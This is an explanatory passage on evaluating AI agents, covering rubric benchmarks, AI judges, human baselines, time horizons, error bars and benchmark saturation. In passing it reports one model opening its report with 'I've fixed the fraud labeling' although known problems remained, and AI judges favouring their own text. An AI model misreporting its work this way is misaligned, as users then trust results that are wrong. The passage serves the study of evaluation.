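Better tests can't check qualities that don't show in a program's behaviour, such as whether an agent warned the user about a risk. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics for this. The benchmark, from the company Surge AI, is named after the rank of a staff engineer, a senior programmer who gets requests like "make this faster" and has to work out what could go wrong. It has 60 tasks and 1,287 criteria, with a median of 22 criteria per task. The agent never sees the criteria.

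Most criteria are rated crux, critical, major or minor. A crux criterion covers the point of the task. Missing a critical criterion makes the work fail, missing a major one may do so, and missing a minor one rarely does. An attempt passes only if it fully meets every crux and critical criterion. Of these, 54 percent test something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent truthfully reported what it had checked.

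Heiner and colleagues keep the real criteria secret but wrote one example. A company's server receives automatic messages from its partners. When the server fails to process a message, it returns an error, and the partner sends the message again. The user wants to stop the resending and asks the agent to make the server report success even when processing fails. This would work, but a failed message could be lost for good. To meet the critical criterion, the agent must either make sure that failed messages aren't lost or warn the user that they may be. Under an accompanying note, the grader should accept any design that prevents the loss, and fail an agent that makes the server report success without keeping a copy of the message or warning the user.

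Suppose the full rubric had six criteria. In the table below, the other five criteria, the weights and both results are invented.

| Criterion | Severity | Weight | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners stop resending failed messages, or the agent explains why they should continue | Crux | 8 | Met | Met |
| Failed messages are not lost, or the agent warns the user | Critical | 4 | Missed | Met |
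| The final report claims only checks that the agent ran | Critical | 4 | Met | Met |
| The new behaviour has an automated test | Major | 2 | Met | Missed |
| The log records why each message failed | Major | 2 | Met | Missed |
| The code follows the project's naming style | Minor | 1 | Met | Missed |
| **Weighted score** | | **21** | **17 (81%)** | **16 (76%)** |
| **Result under the sudo L7 rule** | | | **Fail** | **Pass** |

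Attempt A scores higher with weighted partial credit, but it fails under the sudo L7 rule, while B passes. If the messages are payment confirmations, a company that used A could lose customers' payments without noticing, so the strict rule better shows whether the work is safe to use. A developer trying to improve the agent learns more from the partial score, because A was one warning short of passing. Giving the warning more weight would rank B above A here, but in a rubric with dozens of criteria, many small merits could still outweigh one serious fault.

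The strict rule makes pass rates look low. The benchmark has 374 compulsory criteria, or about six per task. An agent that had a 90 percent chance of meeting each of six criteria, independently of the others, would pass 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶). The best model in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 52.2 percent. Real criteria vary in number and difficulty, and one misunderstanding can make an agent fail several at once, but an agent with this score could still be meeting the great majority of them. The tasks are also difficult because their writers built each one around a place where a leading model had failed.

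In one task, an agent had to make the fraud labels in a set of training data trustworthy. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more labels than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it failed because its report opened with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" although known problems remained. Sonnet's report described the one bug it had fixed and what it couldn't fix without the actual data. Failing Opus is harsh if the aim is to measure programming skill, but it makes more sense if the user is going to rely on the report, because someone who believes the labels are fixed will train a model on the remaining errors.

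### Calibrating an AI judge

The judge in sudo L7 is OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. It reads the transcript, inspects and runs the code, and uses the results of automated tests as evidence. It is never given the severities, which determine which of its verdicts can fail an attempt, so the researchers can apply a different pass rule later without grading the work again.

To calibrate a judge, evaluators have experts label a sample of work, then measure how often the experts agree with each other and how often the judge agrees with them. If the judge's rate is lower, the evaluators read the disputed cases, which may reveal a poor judge or a vague criterion. They then revise the wording and repeat the comparison on new cases, because the new wording may fit only the old ones.

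Heiner and colleagues compared three candidate judges with a software engineer on 293 verdicts from five tasks. The judges agreed with the engineer on 85 to 86 percent, and a second engineer agreed on 85 percent. These figures may be too favourable because, where all three judges had reached the same verdict, both engineers saw it before confirming or overturning it. GPT-6 Sol was not one of the three, although it had done well in an internal comparison that included the same human labels. The judges differed more when choosing the better of two attempts. The second engineer and Gemini 4 Argon each made the same choice as the first engineer on 14 of 15 pairs, but GPT-6 Astra did so on only nine.

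An agreement rate can be misleading when most verdicts are the same. If experts fail 90 of 100 attempts, a judge that fails everything agrees with them 90 percent of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge passes and fails work. In the example both are 0.9, so κ is 0. Complete agreement gives 1.

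In the audit of computer-use agents, the two AI judges agreed on 92.7 percent of the 150 verdicts (κ = 0.71). On the 104 attempts that people also reviewed, the two human groups agreed on 85.6 percent (κ = 0.59), while each human group agreed with each AI judge on 76 to 82 percent (κ = 0.19 to 0.32). These attempts included every case on which the AI judges had disagreed, so they were harder than average, and agreement on a random sample would probably be higher. On the same 104 attempts, the share of failing verdicts that a reviewer considered wrong ranged from 7.7 percent for one AI judge to 20.2 percent for one human group, so an audit with a single reviewer could have reported either figure.

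AI judges can also be biased. Research cited by Heiner and colleagues shows that they can be swayed by the order of two answers, prefer longer answers and favour their own text. A tester can detect the first bias by swapping the answers and checking whether the verdict changes. To limit the effect of the third, a tester can use a judge from a different developer, or at least check whether the judge rates its own developer's models more highly than people do. Judges also need enough evidence to grade accurately. When Dong and colleagues withheld the screenshots from the two AI judges, one detected 8 wrongly failed attempts instead of 14, and the other detected 6 instead of 10.

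When an attempt must meet every compulsory criterion to pass, small grading errors add up. If a judge correctly recognises each satisfied criterion 85 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will pass a flawless attempt with six compulsory criteria only 38 percent of the time (0.85⁶). Claude Fable 5.2's score of 52.2 percent suggests that the judge in sudo L7 is more accurate on compulsory criteria, or that its errors cluster in a few attempts. Calibration should therefore check the final pass or fail result as well as the verdicts on individual criteria.

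### Passing tests and acceptable work

METR has twice compared automated tests with human review of the same code. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 real tasks from two large software projects and passed the original developers' tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its solutions, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be added to the project as written. All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting problems or similar faults. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing solution, compared with 1.3 hours to do an average task from scratch. By that estimate the agent saved work, but a 38 percent score would suggest that some of its solutions were ready to use, and METR found none that were.

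The second study, by METR (2026), was larger and used better-qualified reviewers. Four people who maintain projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 solutions by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without being told whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent. METR used this figure to correct for the reviewers' strictness, so a model whose work the reviewers approved 34 percent of the time would get an adjusted score of 34/68 = 50 percent. After the adjustment, the models' approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below their test scores on average. Roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

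This rejection rate is much higher than the 20 percent in Yu and colleagues' study. The samples differ, but part of the explanation is that maintainers also rejected working code, for instance when it was too long or ignored the project's conventions. Stronger tests would not have caught these problems. In sudo L7, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a new system for splitting charitable donations, and 267 tests passed. The application already had that feature, so the company would have had to maintain two systems for the same job.

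The agents in METR's study had one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and submits a revised version, so the two weren't held to quite the same standard. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults and doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The models tested are also old by now. The result is best read as a warning against treating a test score as the share of real problems that an agent would resolve unaided.

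Epoch AI made a similar comparison with its own work, which includes designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In Hong's November 2026 study, people graded the models' work by hand, and no model met Epoch's standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. As in the invented rubric above, a model can earn most of the points every time and never produce work the employer would accept from its staff. The result also depends on the standard, since two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

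*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a report on an earlier round, gives several reasons why benchmark results differ from performance on real work. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade and set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, not by what people can do. Developers also sometimes train models for the benchmarks. Any of these practices could hide a difference between two models that appears in office work.

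The choice of tasks may also explain part of the 17-point gap. The October round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. With so few tasks, a single one can move a model's average by up to nine points, so two or three could produce a gap of 17. The graders' observations may be more useful to another employer than the averages. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so an employer who let the models grade themselves would probably have missed these faults.

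## Turning graded runs into a result

Suppose the airline runs Tom's task eight times and its agent passes six times. The number to report depends on who will use it. A manager who wants to know what share of such calls will go well can use the pass rate, 75 percent. A customer who calls three times a year needs the chance that all three calls go well, and a programmer who can throw away bad attempts needs the chance that at least one works.

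### One success or all of them

The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each trial of a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

For p = 75 percent and k = 3, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 percent, and pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42 percent. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that have to work every time, such as those that serve customers.

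Pass@k is only useful if somebody can tell which attempt worked. A programmer can run tests on three versions of a function and keep the one that passes, but a customer can't choose the best of three refunds. An attacker who can retry freely can also keep whichever attempt works, so a safety evaluator who reports only the single-trial rate may understate the risk.

The formulas apply to one task at a time, and putting a suite's average into them can give badly wrong answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it had an even chance of passing each task in the last group, so that its average was 50 percent. For eight trials, putting this average into the formulas gives a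 pass@8 of 99.6 percent and a pass^8 of 0.4 percent. Applying the formulas to each task and then averaging gives the correct figures, which are about 67 and 33 percent.

Evaluators also have to estimate these numbers from a limited set of trials. If a model passes six of eight trials, 20 of the 56 possible sets of three trials contain only passes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 20/56, or 36 percent. Cubing the observed 75 percent pass rate gives 42 percent. That method gives estimates that are too high on average, because a pass rate that is too high by chance raises the cube more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it.

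### How a time horizon is fitted

An average score depends on how many easy tasks the set contains. METR's time horizon depends less on this because it relates a model's success to how long each task takes a skilled human. The time horizon is the task length at which the model has a given chance of success, usually 50 or 80 percent.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. It then has the model try each task several times, usually six to eight, and marks every trial as a pass or a fail. Finally, it fits a curve to the results. In a post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the curve as

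P = σ(β(log h − log t)) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the formula from educational testing. The logarithm of h takes the place of the test-taker's ability, and the logarithm of t takes the place of the difficulty. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

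METR fits the curve by finding the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Its suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Each task has a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly resamples families, tasks and trials from its data and refits the curve to each new sample.

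The horizon for any success rate p follows from solving the formula for t:

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The 80 percent horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), where h is the 50 percent horizon and β is the slope. It is one quarter of h for a model with a slope of 1 and one sixteenth of h for a model with a slope of one half.

### Current values and their uncertainty

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported 50 percent horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons at 80 percent are much shorter. In METR's March analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of just over one hour. With an equally shallow curve, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of about two and a half hours, but the slope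 may differ on other tasks.

These numbers are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval is wide because the model had nearly saturated the task suite and because the suite had few very long tasks, many with only guessed human completion times. In January, METR (2026) had raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to only 31.

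The result also depends on the shape of the curve. Models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial, which makes the fitted curve shallower. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raised their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent.

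A few tasks can change the result as much as the choice of curve does. When METR left out the tasks it had published, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on those tasks. METR suspects that the model is simply good at this type of task, and that the drop shows how noisy the estimate is.

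Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether the time a task takes a human is an even scale of difficulty for AI. Fithian fitted a flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes the scale is close to even, so the unevenness is a bigger problem for comparisons among older models than among current ones.

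### What a 27-hour horizon does not mean

The 27 hours measure how long a person would need, not how long the model can work without help. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour.

The horizon also applies mainly to work in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found different horizons in other fields and expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Its tasks are tidier than most real work, and the people it times are new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours.

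Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between such tasks and work inside AI companies. At 80 percent success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are weaker evidence against METR than the title suggests, because METR did not measure the longer horizons, which were converted from another index of benchmark scores. Horizons are probably still longer on benchmarks than on company work. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

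An employer may want a horizon at 99 percent, since few would accept a colleague who fails one job in five. METR doesn't publish one because estimating it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. Extending the March curve for Opus 4.6 to 99 percent gives a horizon of around 15 seconds. This number comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve and doesn't show which jobs the model does reliably.

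### Timing people

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. It is a time for time horizons and a score for most other benchmarks. The International Network advises that baselines be statistically robust, but collecting them takes a lot of labor. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours even if everybody succeeds.

METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent, and asks them to work as fast as they can. These professionals average about five years of relevant experience, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in two hours and another in eight counts as a four-hour task. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates the time.

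The choice of people to compare a model with can easily matter more than the difference between two models, as METR found when it compared its own staff with contractors who didn't know the code. Benchmarks that report a score have a similar problem, since a model that beats GPQA's non-experts has not necessarily matched a specialist. An evaluator should choose the people whose work the decision is about, and report how much they knew about the field and the project.

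Pay affects both effort and persistence. Contractors paid by the hour have little reason to hurry, while those paid a fixed fee for each solved task have a reason to hurry but also to abandon a difficult task and start another. If people who would have needed a long time give up, the average includes only those who finished quickly. A strict time limit has the same effect.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with failed human attempts included, which raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling rate changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could affect the doubling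 rate as well.

A human baseline depends on which tools people may use. If they can use an AI assistant, the evaluator measures a person and a model together, and the baseline will shift whenever a better assistant comes out. If they can't, the baseline may describe a way of working that many programmers have given up. Either can be useful, but a company that wants to know whether an agent would improve on its present staff should let them use their usual tools.

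Even with all of this fixed, individual times vary a lot. METR estimates that 80 percent of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Under METR's statistical model, averaging four people's times would narrow the factor of three to about 1.7. The noise also biases the longest tasks' times upwards, because tasks with overestimated times are more likely to rank among the longest. METR's rough correction for this bias would cut the best models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60 percent.

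### The standard error of an average

Most benchmarks report an average score, which would have been different with other tasks of the same kind. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one set of tasks to another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the standard error by treating the tasks as random draws from a much larger, unseen population.

Let s be the score on a task and n the number of tasks. If the tasks are independent, their variances add up, so the total score has variance n·Var(s). Dividing the total by n to get the average divides its variance by n², which leaves Var(s)/n. The standard error is the square root:

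SE = √(Var(s)/n).

For tasks that a model either passes or fails, Var(s) is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. A model that passes 80 percent of 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 76.5 to 83.5 percent.

This interval accounts for chance in which tasks were sampled, but it doesn't correct a biased choice of tasks. If a designer has left out every task that needs a phone call, adding ten thousand more tasks chosen the same way will narrow the interval around the wrong number. For a regression suite, the interval may be too wide. A developer who wants to know whether an update broke these particular 500 tasks isn't generalising to others, so only the variation from run to run matters.

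Running each task several times reduces the variation between runs of the same task, but not the variation between tasks. Miller works through a case in which the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across tasks. Two trials per task cut the variance of the average by a third, four trials cut it by half, and no number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds. With 500 tasks, the standard error falls from 2.2 percentage points with one trial per task to 1.6 with four. Using the same 2,000 trials on 2,000 different tasks would lower it to 1.1, so running additional tasks is better than repeating the same ones if the additional tasks have already been written.

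Miller advises against removing the variation by setting the model to give its most probable answer every time. On true-or-false questions with the same even spread, this makes every question a certain pass or a certain fail, which triples the variance between questions. It also tests a different setting from the one people will use.

### Tasks that come in groups

Related tasks carry less information than the same number of independent ones. An agent that misunderstands the airline's refund policy may fail all ten tasks about refunds for the same reason. When the scores in a group tend to rise and fall together, their covariances no longer cancel out, and the formula has to include them:

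SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where s̄ is the average score and the sum covers every pair of different tasks from the same group, counted in both orders. If all groups have m tasks and the correlation within them is r, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)r). With no correlation the factor is 1. With perfect correlation it is √m, as if each group were a single task.

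Miller compares the two formulas on results from Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and the correction raises its standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and its standard error rises from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which makes its 2,500 questions about as informative as 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction adds only about 10 percent, so evaluators have to calculate it for each benchmark. Repeated trials of a task also form a group, so counting eight trials of each of 500 tasks as 4,000 independent results would make the interval far too narrow.

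### Small sets of tasks

These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent scores approach a bell curve. The formulas can fail completely when there are few tasks. If the agent passes all eight of the airline's forbidden-refund tasks, the estimated variance is zero and the interval runs from 100 to 100 percent.

The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this. It contains every true rate p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from p instead of the observed score. For eight passes out of eight, it runs from 68 to 100 percent. For the agent that passed 36 of the airline's 40 tasks, it runs from 77 to 96 percent, whereas the simple formula gives 81 to 99. Neither interval accounts for groups of related tasks, so the real uncertainty is larger when tasks are as similar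 as the airline's refund cases.

### Comparing two models

Suppose two models take the same 500 tasks and both score near 80 percent, each with a standard error of 1.8 points. If the evaluator treats the scores as independent, their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is √2 × 1.8, or about 2.5 points. The gap must exceed 1.96 times this, or about 5 points, to be significant at the 95 percent level. Equally good models would produce a gap this large only about one time in twenty.

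But the results are related, because both models tend to pass the easy tasks and fail the hard ones. If a benchmark happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores fall and the gap barely changes. A paired analysis takes advantage of this by calculating the difference on each task first:

SE²(A − B) = SE²(A) + SE²(B) − 2ρ·SE(A)·SE(B),

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores across tasks. With ρ = 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.8 points and the gap needed for significance to about 3.5. Here are invented results with roughly that correlation.

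| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 360 | 50 | 410 |
| **A fails** | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| **Total** | 390 | 110 | 500 |

Model A scores 82 percent and model B scores 78 on the same 500 tasks. The unpaired interval for the gap runs from −1 to 9 points, so an evaluator who has only the two scores can't tell which model is better. Pairing the results by task narrows the interval to between 0.5 and 7.5 points, which makes A's lead significant. The models got the same result on 420 tasks, which don't favour either model. Of the other 80, only A passed 50 and only B passed 30.

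On a small set, the evaluator can compare those disagreements with coin tosses. If two agents disagree on six of the airline's 40 tasks and one of them wins five, its lead is 10 points. Six tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 22 percent of the time, so the lead could easily be luck.

If the 500 tasks came in 100 groups of five, and the differences between the models had a correlation of 0.3 within groups, the gap needed would rise from 3.5 to about 5.2 points. Miller recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation, because readers can't work these out from two separate scores. In one of Miller's examples, "Galleon" beats another fictional model by 2.5 points on one benchmark and loses by 3.1 and 2.7 on two others, but only the win is significant. The benchmark it wins has 5,000 questions, while one of the others has 164 and the third has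 its questions in groups.

An evaluator planning a comparison needs more tasks than these thresholds suggest. If the true gap is 3.5 points, the measured gap will be smaller than 3.5 about half the time. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 5 points with 500 tasks and a correlation of 0.5. Detecting a true gap of 2 points with the same chance would take about 3,100 tasks. Many benchmarks are much smaller, so a lead of one or two points on a single benchmark is usually weak evidence that one model is better.

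### No successes in thirty trials

A score of zero is hard to interpret for the same reason as a perfect score on eight tasks. Suppose a model fails all 30 trials of a dangerous task. If its true success rate were p, and the trials were independent, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰. At p = 10 percent, that is 4 percent, which is unlikely but far from impossible. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at the 95 percent level, the evaluator sets the probability to 5 percent and solves for p:

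p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5 percent.

For larger numbers of trials, 3 divided by the number of trials is a good approximation.

| Trials without a success | Highest compatible success rate (95 percent level) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At a rate of 9.5 percent, an attacker who could try 20 times would have an 86 percent chance of at least one success. If the developer wants to keep that chance below 10 percent, the single-trial rate has to be about 0.5 percent or less, and showing this takes about 570 trials without a success.

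The trials also have to be independent and resemble the attack. Thirty trials of one task can't show how the model would do on another, and if they all fail because of the same broken tool, they provide hardly more evidence than one trial would. Three trials on each of ten tasks can be closer to ten independent results than to thirty, in which case the limit is nearer to 26 percent than to 9.5 percent.

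### Setting a pass mark

A model can score below a human baseline by chance. Suppose cybersecurity apprentices pass 20 percent of a set of 50 independent hacking tasks, and a developer wants to treat a model as less capable than the apprentices only if its success rate is lower than theirs. If the developer does so whenever a model passes nine tasks (18 percent) or fewer, a model exactly as good as the apprentices would be wrongly treated as less capable 44 percent of the time.

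To keep that risk below 5 percent, the developer has to lower the mark to five tasks. But a model with a true rate of 10 percent, half that of the apprentices, would then exceed the mark 38 percent of the time. More tasks reduce both kinds of error. With 200 tasks and a mark of 30, a model as good as the apprentices still has less than a 5 percent chance of being cleared, and one with a true rate of 10 percent is cleared about 99 percent of the time.

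How to divide the risk between the two errors depends on how much harm each would do. Clearing a dangerous model could lead to an attack, while holding back a harmless one wastes the developer's time and keeps a useful product from its customers. A developer that can't add more tasks might accept many false alarms and investigate each one by hand. A company choosing between two spelling checkers has no reason to be so strict.

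The apprentices' 20 percent is also an estimate. If it comes from five people, a different five might have scored 12 or 30 percent, and a mark that treats 20 as exact would then be too lenient or too strict. The developer can time and test more apprentices, or set the mark from the lower end of the interval for their score. It should fix the mark and the number of trials before it sees the model's results, because a developer who keeps adding trials until the result looks safe will clear a dangerous model more often than the calculated 5 percent of the time.

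## How benchmark saturation is defined and measured

People call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are too close together to distinguish the models reliably. For example, OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that six leading models scored between 92.6 and 96.0 percent on GPQA Diamond, a selection from the GPQA science questions. The gaps between neighbouring scores are about one point or less, too small to mean much on a few hundred questions. Some people also use the word for two different events, when a model matches human performance or when one model's score gets close to 100 percent.

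### Human level, the ceiling and telling models apart

The percentage scores below come from the same announcement. The ARC-AGI benchmarks are puzzles whose rules the test-taker must work out, and the third version is interactive. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level maths problems from Epoch AI.

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
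|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 96.0 | 93.7 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 94.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 73.2 | 83.0 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9 | – | – | 30.2 | 7.8 |

On GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-1, the models score near the ceiling and close together. On Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra is near the ceiling, but the other four models' scores span almost 15 points. An evaluator can still use Tier 4 to compare those four, but not to measure how much the next model improves on Astra.

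A model can reach human level on a benchmark before the benchmark is saturated. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, which Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation described as effectively human parity. The benchmark still separates models very well, since Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent and Sol scored 7.8 percent. Astra may not be near the ceiling either. It scored 62.7 percent with the benchmark's standard harness (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*), but OpenAI got 99.9 percent with its own harness, which changes two settings and which OpenAI considers closer to real use.

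A model can also surpass human level while scoring very low on a benchmark. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures from a website of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. All were open in August 2026, so the human score was zero. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent, above the human score, and the four other models scored zero.

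Benchmarks separate models best in the middle of the scale. Epoch AI explains that very bad and extremely bad models both score zero, while very good and extremely good models both score 100. On the S-shaped curve used in educational testing, with a slope of 1, a one-unit gain in ability raises a model's score from 50 to 73 percent if it starts in the middle, but only from 98 to 99 percent if it starts near the top. So when progress on a benchmark slows near the ceiling, the models may still be improving as fast as before.

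### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are too close to distinguish statistically and are approaching the highest score that models can reach in practice. If the scores are this close together but well below that ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. The definition excludes human performance because human baselines are often missing or inconsistent and models can still differ after they pass human level.

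A benchmark's practical ceiling may be below 100 percent. If 10 of its 100 official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 90, and several excellent models may tie at that score. An evaluator who doesn't know about the faulty answers could mistake the tie for stagnation and wait for better models.

Stagnation can occur because all current models lack the same ability, because the scores are too noisy, or because the tasks are insensitive to differences between models. Unlike saturation, it can end without any change to the benchmark. In their slides on *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give ARC-AGI-1 as an example of a benchmark on which models clustered below the ceiling until a new kind of model scored higher. It has since saturated, with five models now at 97.5 or 98.5 percent. The Erdős problems benchmark, on which four models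 scored zero, is stagnant rather than saturated, so it would be a mistake to retire it because those models tie.

### FrontierMath Tier 4, from 5 to 97.6 percent

FrontierMath Tier 4 went from unsaturated to saturated in fourteen months. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI), describes how Epoch AI added the tier to three easier ones as reasoning models improved. Mathematicians, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, each turned a few weeks of research into one problem with an answer that a program can check. Epoch wrote that AI might not be able to solve some of the problems for decades.

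When the tier came out on 11 July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. Five days later, Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported 6.3 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini and zero for most other leading models. A score of 6.3 percent is three of the 48 problems that Epoch kept private, so o4-mini's lead over the models that solved none could easily be luck.

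GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13 percent, around October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. It solved six in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 19 percent, with a standard error of 6 points. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 percent in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. By September, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 83.0 percent and GPT-6 Astra 97.6 percent, which corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 private problems that remained by then.

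Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models tended to look for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. Each problem in the tier has now been solved in at least one run, but this doesn't mean that any model solved them all in one run. The tier has so few problems that each one is worth 2.4 points. 量子位 reports a score of 90.2 percent for Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI reports 87.8, a difference of one problem.

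The rise from 5 to 97.6 percent spans two versions of the test. OpenAI had found more errors than it expected, so Epoch used two AI models to flag suspicious problems, which mathematicians then checked. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 revision corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. Epoch had also raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025, because models were increasingly running out. Some early scores were therefore probably too low. But errors in the problems can't explain most of the rise. Even if the best model at launch had deserved credit for all 19 faulty problems as well as the three it solved, it would have scored 22 out of 50, or 44 percent.

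OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original version, with their solutions. This access could have contaminated the results, but GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher on the 20 problems that Epoch AI had held back (55 percent) than on those 28 (25 percent). Epoch AI did not find the difference statistically significant, and leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern.

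### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap that chance could produce. They first calculate the standard error of the gap:

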